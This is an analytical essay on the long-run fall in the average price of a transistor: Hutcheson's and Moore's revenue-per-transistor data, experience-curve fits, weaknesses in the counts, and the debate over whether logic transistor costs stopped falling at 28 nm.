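# The long-run fall in the average price of a transistor, and what it means for the cost of AI computing

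## How the average price of a transistor is measured

The average price of a transistor is the revenue that the world's chip makers take in during a year, divided by the number of transistors they make that year. It fell from $5.52 in 1954 to roughly 0.3 nanodollars (billionths of a dollar) in 2022. Because it is a price, it includes design, packaging and the seller's profit as well as the expense of running the factory. It can therefore change differently from the cost of manufacturing one working transistor.

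A transistor is an electrical switch. Nearly all of today's transistors are metal-oxide-semiconductor devices. Laws (2018), in *13 Sextillion & Counting*, describes these as a sandwich of a silicon base, an insulating layer of oxide, and a metal electrode on top whose voltage controls the current through the silicon. Until the early 1960s, electronics firms mostly bought transistors individually and wired them to other parts by hand. An integrated circuit, or chip, holds many transistors on one piece of silicon, and the factory makes the wiring between them as part of the same process. Fairchild Semiconductor, a Californian company, announced the first silicon chip in 1961. It had four transistors, according to *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*, Chris Mack's 2015 history in IEEE Spectrum.

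Logic chips, such as processors, perform computations, while memory chips store bits. DRAM is a computer's working memory, and NAND flash is the storage in phones and solid-state drives. Factories make both logic and memory chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. The industry calls each generation of the manufacturing process a node and names it after a length, such as 28 nanometres (nm), although the length no longer measures any feature of the chip.

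In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, published in April 1965, Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild, explained why integration would make electronics cheap. Moore (1965) argued that doubling the number of components in a simple circuit almost halves the cost of each one, because the same piece of silicon in the same package carries more of them. Past a certain number, though, the yield (the share of chips that work) drops and the cost per component rises again. Each stage of the technology therefore has a number of components at which the cost per component is lowest. Moore put this number at 50 in 1965 and observed that it had been doubling roughly every year. He projected that it would reach about 1,000 by 1970, with each component at a tenth of its 1965 cost, and 65,000 by 1975. The original Moore's law described the growth of this number. Moore revised the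 doubling time to two years in 1975, and people have since applied the name to almost any steep trend in electronics.

### Revenue divided by transistors

Moore later preferred to look at the industry's whole output. In a conference talk, he plotted chip revenue and the number of transistors shipped, then divided revenue by transistors to get the average price. Moore (2003) said in *Keynote Transcript* that the average fell "from about a dollar to two-tenths of a micro-buck", or 200 nanodollars, between 1968 and 2002. Moore (2006) repeated the calculation in *Moore's Law at 40* and got about 100 nanodollars.

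The best-known record comes from G. Dan Hutcheson of VLSI Research, a market-research firm that later became part of TechInsights. Hutcheson's 2006 slides, *Moore's Law and the race to the bottom*, include the data sheet behind their charts, which gives a price for every year from 1954 to 2006. The table below shows some of its rows, with two later years added.

| Year | World chip revenue | Transistors made | Average price per transistor |
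|---|---|---|---|
| 1954 | $7 million | 1.3 × 10⁶ | $5.52 |
| 1965 | $1.9 billion | 2.5 × 10⁹ | $0.79 |
| 1970 | $3.3 billion | 9.1 × 10¹¹ | $0.0036 |
| 1990 | $63 billion | 2.1 × 10¹⁵ | 30,284 nanodollars |
| 2000 | $204 billion | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | 700 nanodollars |
| 2006 | $214 billion | 3.0 × 10¹⁸ | 72 nanodollars |
| 2014 | $336 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁰ | about 1.3 nanodollars |
| 2022 | $574 billion | almost 2 × 10²¹ | about 0.3 nanodollars |

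The 2006 row is almost certainly a forecast, because the slides already mark the 2005 revenue as one. The 2014 count is also Hutcheson's, and the blog Conversable Economist quotes it as 250 billion billion transistors, or 8 trillion a second. The 2022 count is a TechInsights forecast. The revenue for 2014 and 2022 is the industry's official sales total. Mack's figure of "a nanodollar or so" in IEEE Spectrum fits the 2014 result. The Conversable Economist post gives the price as a billionth of a penny, which must be a slip for a billionth of a dollar, because at a billionth of a penny each, all the transistors made in 2014 would have sold for only $2.5 billion.

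The average price of a transistor fell from 79 cents in 1965 to a forecast 72 nanodollars in 2006, a factor of about 11 million, which matches the round figure of a ten-million-fold fall. Without the forecast year, the series ends in 2005 and the factor is 6 million. Extending the series to 2022 gives a factor of about 2.8 billion, so the ten-million figure is now too small by a factor of more than 200.

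The average price of a transistor has fallen at widely varying rates. It fell by about 66% a year from 1965 to 1970, about 22% a year from 1970 to 1995, and about 35% a year from 1995 to 2006. The later data points imply a fall of about 39% a year from 2006 to 2014 and only 17 or 18% a year from 2014 to 2022. Two end points from separate publications are weak evidence for a slowdown, but the difference between the last two rates is large.

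Most of the fall comes from putting more transistors into each device. The price of a transistor is the price of a semiconductor device divided by its number of transistors, and Hutcheson's sheet lists both. In 1965 the average device sold for $1.13 and held 1.4 transistors. In 2006 it sold for 48 cents and held 6.7 million. The lower device price accounts for a factor of just over two in the fall, and the higher transistor count for a factor of 4.7 million. From 1979 onwards the average device always sold for between 30 and 70 cents.

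All these prices are in current dollars, unadjusted for inflation. Hutcheson's 2015 chart, made for the fiftieth anniversary of Moore's paper, appears to use constant dollars. Courtland's *How Much Did Early Transistors Cost?* notes that the chart's average price for 1965 is close to $8, which it gives as the 2015 equivalent of one dollar in about 1960. The 79 cents in the data sheet is about $6 in 2015 dollars, so an inflation adjustment is the most likely explanation for the chart's higher price. Between 1965 and 2014, the average price fell about 590-million-fold in current dollars and more than four-billion-fold in constant dollars.

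### What goes into the average

Nearly all the transistors counted are in memory chips, but most of the revenue comes from other products. In Hutcheson's sheet, DRAM accounts for about 98% of the transistors and a tenth of the revenue in 2003.

| 2003 | Share of transistors | Share of revenue | Price per transistor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRAM | 98% | 10% | about 20 nanodollars |
| Everything else | 2% | 90% | about 7,500 nanodollars |
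| All semiconductors | 100% | 100% | 194 nanodollars |

Hardly any buyer paid 194 nanodollars per transistor. At that price, the average DRAM chip of 2003, with 193 million transistors, would have cost about $37, but its makers received less than $4. A Pentium 4 processor with 55 million transistors would have cost about $11, a small fraction of what Intel charged. The DRAM price has some independent support, since Moore told his 2003 audience that a dollar bought 50 million DRAM transistors, or 20 nanodollars each.

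The figure of 7,500 nanodollars for "everything else" is a poor guide to the price of a logic transistor. The category includes processors and flash memory, but also discrete parts, such as single power transistors and diodes, which made up about two-thirds of the 367 billion devices sold in 2003. Those parts add revenue but almost nothing to the transistor count.

The figure of 7,500 nanodollars is also fragile, because it rests on a small difference between two large estimates. If the DRAM count were 1% lower and the total unchanged, the figure would be about 5,300 nanodollars; if the count were 1% higher, it would be about 13,000. Revisions of that size do happen. An earlier edition of the sheet, in Hutcheson (2003), *Moore's Law*, gives a DRAM count for 2000 about 4% below the one in the 2006 slides. The older count gives a non-DRAM price of some 5,200 nanodollars for that year, and the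 newer one 7,600. Even with such revisions, the prices of DRAM and other transistors in 2003 would still differ by a factor of some hundreds.

By 2016 memory's share of the count had grown further. Wally Rhines, then head of the chip-design software company Mentor Graphics, told an industry forum that 99.7% of the transistors manufactured were memory. *99.7% of Transistors Manufactured Are Memory* (McLellan, 2016) reports the rates of decline from the same talk: 39% a year for DRAM and flash, 21% for all other semiconductors, and 37% for the total. Because the total follows memory so closely, a slowdown confined to logic could last for years and barely affect the average.

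By a rough calculation, transistors outside memory sold for an average of more than 200 nanodollars each in 2014, compared with 1.3 nanodollars for all transistors. This assumes that 0.3% of the transistors made that year, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷, were outside memory. It also makes the cautious assumption that they earned only half of that year's revenue.

Memory prices also rise during shortages and fall during gluts, which moves the average by changing revenue. If memory prices double and output stays the same, the average rises by a percentage equal to memory's share of revenue, which was a tenth in 2003 and a little over a quarter in 1995, when DRAM was expensive. High memory prices, as in 1995 and 2026, can therefore raise the average even if the factories' technology hasn't changed.

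Growing output has hidden the effect of shortages on the average price. In 1988, DRAM prices per transistor rose by 72%, but the average price of all transistors still fell by about 20% because the industry made 63% more of them than the year before. The effect of gluts is easier to see. Between 1995 and 1998, DRAM revenue fell from $41 billion to $14 billion while DRAM output rose about sixfold, and the average price of all transistors fell by 84%. Part of the fast decline after 1995 therefore came from a collapse in the prices memory makers could charge.

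### Weak points in the count

Revenue is known more reliably than the number of transistors, because companies report their sales but nobody reports how many transistors are shipped. Hutcheson's totals are the number of devices shipped multiplied by an average number of transistors per device, and that average seems to be assumed for some years. For example, it grows by the same 3.3% in each year from 1962 to 1965, which suggests interpolation between two better-known values.

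The sheet lists more DRAM transistors than transistors of all kinds in 2001, 2002 and 2004 to 2006, which is impossible. The excess is largest in 2004, at 32%. This has only a modest effect on the price series. If the DRAM count is right, the true total must be at least as large, so the average price was at most 139 nanodollars in 2004 instead of 185, and at most 62 in 2006 instead of 72. That would raise the factor by which the price has fallen since 1965 from 11 million to nearly 13 million. The inconsistency affects any attempt to separate memory from other transistors much more, and 2000 and 2003 are the only rows from 2000 onward that can be used for that purpose.

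A second problem distorts some year-to-year price changes in the 1970s and early 1980s. For 1973–74 and 1979–81, and for most years before 1965, Hutcheson divided revenue by a lower count, labelled "Merchant Producers only". Merchant producers sell chips on the open market rather than making them for their own machines. Switching from this count back to the main one creates or exaggerates price falls. The sheet shows a 33% drop in 1982, but the price is unchanged if the main count is used for both 1981 and 1982. Using the main count for both 1974 and 1975 reduces the 1975 drop from 46% to 13%. The rates of decline between 1965, 1970, 1995 and 2006 are unaffected because all four years use the main count.

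The figures for the late 1960s are harder to correct. Hutcheson's average price for 1968 is 3 cents, while Moore's is about a dollar. Differences in revenue cannot explain a gap that large. Moore said that output had grown 300-million-fold by 2002, to around 10¹⁸ transistors, which implies about 3 billion in 1968, but Hutcheson's sheet lists 86 billion. The same sheet lists 367 million integrated circuits for 1968, apparently from an American trade yearbook. Even if the world made twice as many, the average chip would have held more than a hundred transistors, which seems high for a market still full of simple circuits. Another reason to doubt Hutcheson's figures is that they show the average price falling about 220-fold between 1965 and 1970, while Moore had expected the cost of a component to fall tenfold.

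So the fall of 66% a year in the late 1960s is the least certain part of the record, and some of it probably happened in the 1970s. The total fall is better supported because the two series are close at both ends. Moore's starts at about a dollar, and Hutcheson's is at 79 cents three years earlier. In 2002 they are at 200 and 254 nanodollars. A few other early prices are also of roughly the right size. The Computer History Museum's *What Happened on May 10th* gives $2.50 for a Texas Instruments transistor in 1954, about half of Hutcheson's average for that year. The physicist Carver Mead remembered students at the California Institute of Technology paying about a dollar in 1960, when the sheet has $2.75.

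For recent years, the disagreement is about how many transistors have been made. The analyst Jim Handy, whose estimates Laws reports, put the number ever made at 2.9 × 10²¹ in 2014 and at 13 × 10²¹ in 2018. Hutcheson's figures imply a much lower total for 2014. He wrote that the industry made more transistors that year than in all the years before 2011, so even if 2011, 2012 and 2013 had each matched 2014, the total would have been below 1.25 × 10²¹. Flash memory may explain part of the gap, since one flash transistor can store two or three bits, and counting bits therefore gives a larger number than counting transistors. If Handy is right, recent average prices are several times lower than the ones in the table. This would have little effect on the average rate of decline from 1965 to 2022, since a fivefold error in the final count would change it only from about 32% a year to about 34%.

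## The experience curve fitted to transistor prices

An experience curve plots the price of a product against the total number of units ever made, with both axes logarithmic. The aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 that the cost of aircraft follows a straight line on such a plot. Forecasters now call the relationship Wright's law:

price = a × (cumulative output)^(−b)

In this formula, a is the price of the first unit and b is the steepness of the line. Doubling cumulative output multiplies the price by 2^(−b), so every doubling lowers the price by the same percentage, 1 − 2^(−b), called the learning rate. If b is 0.32, for example, each doubling lowers the price by 20%.

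Comparing 1965 with 2006 in Hutcheson's data sheet gives a rough estimate of b. The yearly counts add up to 7.6 × 10⁹ transistors made by the end of 1965 and 8.4 × 10¹⁸ by the end of 2006, an increase of 30.0 doublings. Over the same period, the average price fell from 79 cents to 72 nanodollars, or 23.4 halvings. So b is 23.4 ÷ 30.0, or 0.78, and the learning rate is 42%. Cumulative output has to double about 1.3 times for the price to halve.

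Ending the fit at 2005, to exclude the forecast for 2006, changes the learning rate only to 41%. Adjusting for inflation changes it more. US consumer prices rose a little over sixfold between 1965 and 2006, so the price of a transistor in constant dollars halved about 26 times. This raises b to 0.87 and the learning rate to 45%.

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, got a similar slope from 38 years of transistor data. They compared each year's change in the logarithm of price with that year's change in the logarithm of cumulative output, rather than fitting a line to the price levels. They estimate b at 0.849, which means the price falls by about 44% with each doubling of cumulative output. In their data, the price fell by an average of 39% a year while cumulative output grew by 79%.

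The two estimates come from partly related data, so their agreement means less than it would if the data were unrelated. Lafond and colleagues took most of their series from a database at the Santa Fe Institute. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, list the database's sources, which include Moore's retrospective *Moore's Law at Forty* (2006) but not VLSI Research. The transistor series therefore probably comes from Moore. The numbers also fit, since the fall Moore reports, from about a dollar in 1968 to about 100 nanodollars, works out at 38 or 39% a year after inflation.

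Moore and Hutcheson used the same method, and their revenue figures probably overlap. *No Exponential Is Forever* (Moore, 2003) credits the revenue to WSTS, the industry's statistical organisation, and Hutcheson's sheet credits several entries to the Semiconductor Industry Association, which publishes the WSTS totals. The transistor counts look more independent, since Moore's came from Intel and the market-research firm Dataquest, and the two series differ about thirtyfold on the price in 1968. The similar slopes are therefore some reassurance about the transistor counts, but not about the method the two series share.

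### Cumulative output or the passage of time

A straight line on an experience curve doesn't show that making more transistors lowers their price, because the price could be falling for another reason, such as research, while output happens to grow. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) credits Devendra Sahal with showing in 1979 how easily this combination produces Wright's law.

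If the price falls exponentially with time, as e^(−mt), and cumulative output grows as e^(gt), then eliminating t makes the price proportional to (cumulative output)^(−m/g). This is Wright's law with b = m/g, and it holds whatever caused the price to fall. In the transistor data of Lafond and colleagues, m is 0.498 and g is 0.582, so m/g is 0.856, almost the same as the 0.849 they estimated for b directly.

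Forecasting tests have not clearly separated the two explanations. Nagy and colleagues tested several formulas on inflation-adjusted prices for 62 technologies, including transistors and DRAM. They fitted each formula to the data up to a given year and compared its forecasts with later prices. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, closely followed by an exponential trend in time, which they call Moore's law. A formula based on each year's output, which represents economies of scale, was clearly worse only over short horizons. Output grew roughly exponentially for nearly all 62 technologies, and Nagy and colleagues concluded that they would need cases without such growth to distinguish Wright's law from the time trend.

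Lafond and colleagues ran a similar comparison on 51 technologies. For every product and every possible starting year, they fitted both laws to the previous five yearly changes and forecast up to 20 years ahead. For Wright's law, they used the cumulative output that actually occurred in the forecast years, which a real forecaster would not know. Even so, its errors were only slightly smaller than those of the time trend.

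The mathematics explains why. Let σ be the typical size of the random shock to the logarithm of price in one year. For a time trend fitted to m yearly changes (m is now a number of years), the expected squared error τ years ahead is

σ² × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term accounts for shocks that accumulate, and the τ²/m term accounts for error in estimating the slope from limited data. For Wright's law, τ²/m becomes the square of the total future growth in log cumulative output, divided by the sum of the squares of its past yearly growth. If that growth is the same amount r every year, this is (rτ)²/(mr²), which equals τ²/m again. Wright's law can forecast better than the time trend only when the growth of cumulative output varies a lot, and adding up past production smooths out most of the variation. For transistors, the unexplained yearly movement in log price is 0.226 under Wright's law, about 6%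 less than the 0.240 under the time trend.

The choice between the laws still matters to anyone who can influence output. If production lowers cost, a government or a large buyer can make a technology cheaper by ordering more of it, but extra orders do little to lower the cost if it falls over time because of research done elsewhere. Lafond and colleagues consider the correlation between cost and cumulative production well established but the causal link unproven.

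### Revenue divided by output

Transistors pose a further problem because their average price is calculated by dividing revenue by output. Production has grown so fast that recent years always make up most of the cumulative total. In Hutcheson's sheet, the years 2004 to 2006 account for 71% of all transistors. Cumulative output therefore rises almost in step with yearly output, and the experience curve is close to a plot of revenue divided by output against output. Such a plot slopes downwards unless revenue grows as fast as output.

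Between 1965 and 2006, yearly output rose about 1.2-billion-fold, or 30.2 doublings, while revenue rose only 110-fold, or 6.8 doublings, so the average price halved 23.4 times. With the same output and no growth in revenue, the learning rate would have been 50%. The learning rate would have been 37% if revenue in 2006 had been ten times higher, at more than $2 trillion, and 46% if it had been ten times lower. A hundredfold range of revenue therefore changes the learning rate by only nine percentage points.

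The slope was not steady within the period, and revenue helps to explain that too.

| Period | Growth in revenue | Doublings of cumulative output | Halvings of price | Price fall per year | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965–1975 | 2.9-fold | 11.5 | 9.8 | 49% | 45% |
| 1975–1990 | 11-fold | 8.3 | 4.9 | 20% | 34% |
| 1990–2006 | 3.4-fold | 10.3 | 8.7 | 31% | 44% |
| 1965–2006 | 110-fold | 30.0 | 23.4 | 33% | 42% |

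At first sight these figures favour Wright's law over a time trend. The price fell fastest in the decade when output was doubling fastest and slowest when output was doubling slowest, whereas a constant trend in time would have given the same yearly fall throughout. But the division alone would produce this pattern if revenue grew at a steady pace. The learning rate was lowest between 1975 and 1990, when revenue grew fastest, which is also what the division implies. (The figures for the late 1960s are the shakiest in the sheet, so the first row deserves the least weight.)

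The fall in price is still real. Chip makers had to find ways to produce 1.2 billion times as many transistors for 110 times the money, and arithmetic didn't guarantee that they would succeed or that anyone would want the transistors. If buyers had wanted only a million times as many, the same fall in price would have shrunk the industry's revenue by about 90%.

The number of transistors sold doubled 30.2 times while the price halved 23.4 times, so each 1% fall in price went with a rise of roughly 1.3% in the number sold. Economists call this ratio the price elasticity of demand, and when it is above 1, total spending rises as the price falls. This estimate is crude because rising incomes and new uses for chips also increased demand.

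Given the same figure, the experience curve could also be a demand curve, with costs falling for whatever reason and buyers responding by taking more transistors. If the quantity bought is proportional to price^(−1.3), then price is proportional to quantity^(−1/1.3), or about quantity^(−0.77), which is practically the slope of the experience curve. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge this possible reverse causality but leave it out of their model. Manufacturers' own cost records would be a better test, because they don't depend on dividing sales by output, but chip makers rarely publish them.

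### Rhines's case that the curve will outlast Moore's law

In Scientific American's *Moore's Law and the Future of Solid-State Electronics*, Wally Rhines of Mentor Graphics called the experience curve "as near a law of nature as exists" in manufacturing and described Moore's law as a special case of the curve. *Predicting Semiconductor Business Trends After Moore's Law* (Rhines, 2019) develops the argument in a chapter that the industry website SemiWiki also published.

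The chapter starts with a commercial use of the curve that predates Moore's law. Texas Instruments would work out the cost of a new transistor from its first 1,000 units and project the cost at 100,000. It could then sell at a loss early on, win the largest share of the market, and profit once volume had brought the cost down. This is better evidence for learning than the industry-wide average, because the company used its own costs for a particular product.

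Rhines argues that the curve will hold as long as anyone makes transistors or an equivalent switch. Moore's law depends on fitting more components on a chip, but the curve can continue through any change that lowers cost. As cumulative production grows, each doubling takes longer, so the price falls more slowly in calendar time even if the learning rate stays the same. Eventually inflation could outpace the improvement, and the price would rise in current dollars while still falling in constant dollars.

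Rhines puts the fall in revenue per transistor in 2019 at about 32% a year. This is probably the long-run trend rather than the change in that year, because it matches the average since 1965 and Rhines gives the same figure for 2017, during a memory shortage.

The later counts in Hutcheson's series allow a rough check of the slowdown in the price decline. If output grew steadily between the counts for 2006, 2014 and 2022, the cumulative total doubled about 6.1 times in the first eight years and 3.8 times in the next eight. At a constant learning rate of 42%, the yearly fall in price would have slowed from 34% to 23%. It actually slowed from 39% to 17 or 18%. Slower growth in output accounts for part of the slowdown, as Rhines expected, but the learning rate also appears to have dropped, from about 48% to 33%. Estimates of recent output differ by several times, so this is weak evidence against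 a constant learning rate.

Rhines also draws separate curves for memory and for everything else, which is an improvement because the combined curve partly reflects a change in what the industry makes. DRAM made up less than 2% of the transistors in Hutcheson's data in 1975 and 98% in 2003. Lafond and colleagues estimate a learning rate of about 38% for DRAM alone and 44% for all transistors, but neither figure can be used to forecast the price of logic chips.

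The data points for 2017 and 2018 lie above Rhines's line. Rhines attributes this to the shortage of memory, especially DRAM, and treats it as temporary, because a period above the line is normally followed by one of similar size below it. The 1990s fit this description well. In Hutcheson's sheet, the price of a DRAM transistor was almost the same in 1995 as in 1992, although output had grown nearly fivefold. The price then fell by 95% in three years, so the average decline from 1992 to 1998 was 39% a year, which is a normal rate.

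In general, however, there is little evidence that prices return to the line after a shock. Farmer and Lafond modelled the costs of 53 technologies as a random walk with drift, in which a shock permanently shifts the path and costs then decline from the new level. On average, this gave better forecasts than fitting a fixed trend line, especially over short horizons. Lafond and colleagues also ran preliminary tests of whether prices return to the experience curve and generally found no sign of it, though most of their series are too short for a firm answer. These data don't support the assumption that the price effects of every shortage will fully reverse.

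Rhines's central claim is also hard to refute. Slower growth in output can explain a slower fall in price, and a shortage can explain a price above the line. Only a lasting change in the learning rate would count against it, and detecting one requires reliable transistor counts. The available counts are the weakest part of the record.

### Doublings of what?

A learning rate means little unless the forecaster knows what is on the horizontal axis. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) needed to know how many times the number of robots must double before their cost halves. They collected figures for other sectors because they lacked good data on robots. Their table gives 1 to 2.5 doublings of production for hardware industries, 2 to 10 for energy, and 0.2 for Moore's law, which they describe as "famously an outlier".

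As an experience curve, 0.2 would be extraordinary, because making 15% more transistors would halve their cost and a doubling would lower it by 97%. Halving the price takes about 1.3 doublings on Hutcheson's data and about 1.2 on the estimate of Lafond and colleagues. Both figures are within the hardware range, which Davidson and Hadshar took from Nagy and colleagues. The Nagy database already includes transistors, so transistors affect two rows of the table, with very different results.

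The 0.2 comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which found that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Lecture slides with the same title explain that the paper measures research effort as the research spending of chip companies and equipment makers divided by the wage of a highly skilled worker. An 18-fold increase is 4.2 doublings of effort. Over roughly the same period, chip density doubled about 21 times, at one doubling every two years, and 4.2 ÷ 21 is 0.2. The figure is the number of doublings of research effort per doubling of density, and it doesn't measure transistor sales or prices.

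Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge in a footnote that Bloom and colleagues measure research spending, not units produced. They justify substituting one for the other by assuming that research on robots would double each time the number of robots doubles. That assumption fails badly for chips, because cumulative output doubled 30 times between 1965 and 2006 while research effort doubled only a few times.

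The difference between 0.2 and 1.3 doublings would be large in Davidson and Hadshar's model, where halving the cost of robots doubles the growth rate of the robot population. If halving the cost took 0.2 doublings, the growth rate would double after a 15% increase in the number of robots, whereas at 1.3 doublings it would take about 2.4 times as many robots. Their main estimate doesn't depend on the 0.2 figure, because they settle on a range of 1 to 5 doublings. The corrected figure for transistors falls near the low end of that range, where growth accelerates fastest.

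Even when price is plotted against units produced, a high learning rate need not mean rapid progress. In the data of Lafond and colleagues, milk has an exponent of 2.6, three times that of transistors, which implies that its price falls 83% with each doubling of cumulative output. But milk's cumulative output grows by only 0.7% a year, so a doubling takes about a century and the price falls 2% a year. Transistors became cheap so quickly because their cumulative output doubled about every 16 months for four decades.

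## Whether the cost of a logic transistor stopped falling at 28 nanometres

The average price of all transistors can't show whether a newer node makes logic transistors cheaper, because almost all the transistors in the average are memory. The answer depends on what a wafer costs and how many working transistors it carries:

cost per working transistor = wafer cost ÷ (transistors per wafer × yield)

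If a new node doubles transistor density and raises the cost of a wafer by 30%, while yield stays the same, a transistor costs 1.3 ÷ 2, or 0.65 times as much as before, a fall of 35%. If density rises only 1.3-fold and the wafer costs 40% more, a transistor costs 1.4 ÷ 1.3, or about 1.08 times as much, a rise of 8%. Lower yield can also cancel the saving. In the first example, a transistor would cost the same as before if the share of working chips fell from 80% to 52%.

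"Wafer cost" can mean what a manufacturer spends to make a wafer or what a foundry charges for one, which includes the foundry's profit. Foundries, such as Taiwan's TSMC, make chips to other firms' designs. Their customers also pay for design work and for masks, the patterned plates that carry the circuit's image. These costs are fixed, so the amount per transistor falls as the customer sells more chips.

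Flamm (2018), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, explains why the cost of manufacturing a transistor fell so steadily for decades. Each node made features 30% smaller, which halved the area of a transistor. Processing a wafer became more expensive, but manufacturers occasionally moved to larger wafers, which brought the cost per square centimetre back down. The cost of a transistor therefore roughly halved with each node, a fall of 21% a year when nodes arrived every three years and almost 30% a year when they arrived every two, as they did from the mid-1990s. The last move to larger wafers came around 2002, and the next one, which the industry expected at 22 nm, never happened.

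Meanwhile, wafers needed more processing. Below 28 nm, printing machines could no longer draw the finest patterns in one exposure, so manufacturers split them over two or more masks and repeated the work for each, a technique called multiple patterning. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light with a much shorter wavelength and replace some of the repeated exposures, but each machine costs about $200 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make*. Transistors also changed shape to reduce current leakage. At 16/14 nm, foundries moved from flat transistors to FinFETs, in which the gate wraps around three sides of an upright fin. TSMC's 2 nm process uses gate-all-around transistors, which need still more steps.

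Density gains shrank as well. Flamm reports that Intel's area per transistor fell by about 38% per node from 130 to 22 nm, rather than 50%, mainly because the wiring became more complex. Logic chips also contain fast memory called SRAM. According to Zvi Or-Bach, head of the chip-technology company MonolithIC 3D, SRAM cells stopped shrinking at 5 nm, so a chip with a lot of SRAM gains less from a newer node.

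### The claim and the estimates behind it

Or-Bach is also the best-known proponent of the claim that costs stopped falling at 28 nm. *Moore's Law Has Stopped at 28nm!* (Design & Reuse, March 2014) carried Or-Bach's prediction that chip makers would still double the number of transistors in a device, "but not at lower cost", and Or-Bach expected the cost to rise for most applications. MonolithIC 3D develops a way to stack layers of transistors instead of shrinking them. Or-Bach presents that technology as the long-term alternative in *Moore's Law to keep on 28nm*.

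The numbers came from International Business Strategies (IBS), a consultancy run by Handel Jones that estimates the cost of a gate, a basic logic circuit made of a few transistors. Jones (2014), in *FinFETs Not the Best Silicon Road*, estimated a higher cost per gate at 20 nm and 16/14 nm than at 28 nm. Semiconductor Digest reported his wafer costs as about $2,600 at 28 nm and $3,200 at 20 nm.

That 23% increase is too small by itself to make transistors more expensive. If 20 nm had doubled the density, yield would have had to drop by 38%, say from 80% to 49%, to cancel the gain. In *Handel Jones*, a 2016 thread on the AnandTech forum, witeken quotes an article in which Jones says that density grows faster than wafer cost but that falling yields raise the cost of a gate. Jones accepts that the cost could fall if yield stayed constant.

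IBS's forecasts also changed. In *10nm Chips Promise Lower Costs*, Jones (2015) expected large benefits from scaling at 10 nm. Two months later, in *Semiconductor Industry from 2015 to 2025*, Jones made the projection for 10/7 nm conditional on high yields. Yet the IBS table in *Moore's Law did indeed stop at 28nm* (Or-Bach, 2016) shows gate costs rising with every FinFET generation. IBS presented that table at an event for FD-SOI, a rival process that keeps transistors flat by building them on an insulating layer. Members of the AnandTech forum noted that Jones often promoted FD-SOI, and one said the chart came from a paper that Soitec, which makes FD-SOI wafers, had paid for.

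Evidence from Samsung, a manufacturer, gives some support to the claim that the cost stopped falling at 28 nm. Its foundry marketing director, Kelvin Low, said that the cost per transistor had risen at 14 nm and would keep rising, and a 2016 Samsung slide showed 28 nm as the cheapest node per transistor. Low was recommending a 28 nm FD-SOI process at the time, but Samsung also sold 14 nm wafers and had little reason to exaggerate their cost.

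Milind Shah repeated the claim in December 2023 at IEDM, a leading conference on transistor technology. Shah, whom TechSpot's *Google manager claims Moore's Law has been dead for 10 years* identifies as Google's head of chip packaging, said that the scaling of transistor cost "stalled at 28 nm and remains flat". His chart showed the cost of 100 million gates relative to their cost at 28 nm. The cost at later nodes was the same or higher, and PC Gamer's *Google says per-transistor chip costs stopped getting cheaper 10 years ago* describes 5 nm and 3 nm as slightly more expensive. Neither Or-Bach nor Tom's Hardware gives a source for Shah's figures, so the figures may not be independent of IBS.

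Shah was referring to "0.7X" scaling, the old pattern in which each new node cut the cost of a transistor by 30%. Costs could still fall after that pattern ended, and the evidence that it ended is much better than the evidence that costs stopped falling altogether.

### Intel's costs and Yeric's objection

Intel maintained that its cost per transistor was still falling. In *Moore's Law: A Path Going Forward*, Holt (2016), Intel's head of manufacturing, acknowledged that the cost of processing a given area of silicon was rising faster than before, but argued that density had grown fast enough at 14 nm to keep the cost per transistor on its historical trend. Flamm read the figures off a version of Intel's cost chart that the company showed investors in 2015. From 22 to 14 nm, the cost per area rose 29%, the area per transistor fell by about half, and the cost per transistor fell 38%, much as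 in the first example above.

Intel had an interest in reassuring shareholders, and its figures are inconsistent. In 2012 it told investors that its cost per transistor had fallen 89% between the 90 nm and 22 nm nodes. In 2015 it put the fall between the same nodes at 74%, which made the cost seem to be falling faster at the latest nodes than before. Flamm thinks Intel had switched from the density of finished chips to a theoretical density that ignores some of the space needed for wiring.

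Even if Intel's costs kept falling, other companies' costs may not have. A set of masks cost $450,000 to $700,000 at 130 nm and an estimated $10 million to $18 million at 14 nm. Intel could spread that cost over perhaps 300 to 400 million processors a year, but most foundry customers sold far fewer chips.

According to *Moore's Law at 50* (McLellan, 2016), Greg Yeric of the chip-design company ARM objected at IEDM in 2015 that all the graphs showing rising costs came from a single IBS report based on a model. He also warned that forecasters give too much weight to early data from a new node and underestimate how much yield improves with volume. ARM licenses processor designs to chip makers, so it benefits when they keep designing new chips.

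Besides the IBS report, Flamm cites public complaints from Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and Broadcom that their costs at foundries were falling more slowly or not at all. Customers have an obvious reason to complain about prices, but Nvidia and AMD also skipped 20 nm and kept their graphics chips at 28 nm for five years. Cost may not have been the only reason, since Jones also criticised 20 nm for leaking too much current.

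Sales volume helps to explain the disagreement. In Yeric's estimates, the cost per transistor kept falling for a product that sold 100 million units, but was much flatter for one that sold 300,000. IBS data quoted by Design & Reuse put the cost of designing a chip's hardware at $50 million at 28 nm and $193 million at 16/14 nm. The extra $143 million adds $1.43 to the cost of each chip if 100 million are sold, but $477 if 300,000 are. Flamm suspects that IBS's chart of gate costs includes the cost of design and masks. If so, the chart could be right for a small customer even while the manufacturing cost of a transistor was falling.

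### Prices from 16 nm to 3 nm

Flamm's price data show a slowdown, but they don't establish that it began at 28 nm. Quality-adjusted prices for foundry wafers fell 16% in 2005 and only 8% in 2010, before 28 nm chips went on sale. The quality-adjusted list prices of Intel's desktop processors fell 73% a year around 2000 and 3% a year from 2010 to 2014. But in about 2010 Intel began a campaign to raise its profit margins, so its prices could have levelled off while its costs kept falling. Flamm also disputes a study by Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, which found that processor prices were still falling by about 40% a year up to 2012.

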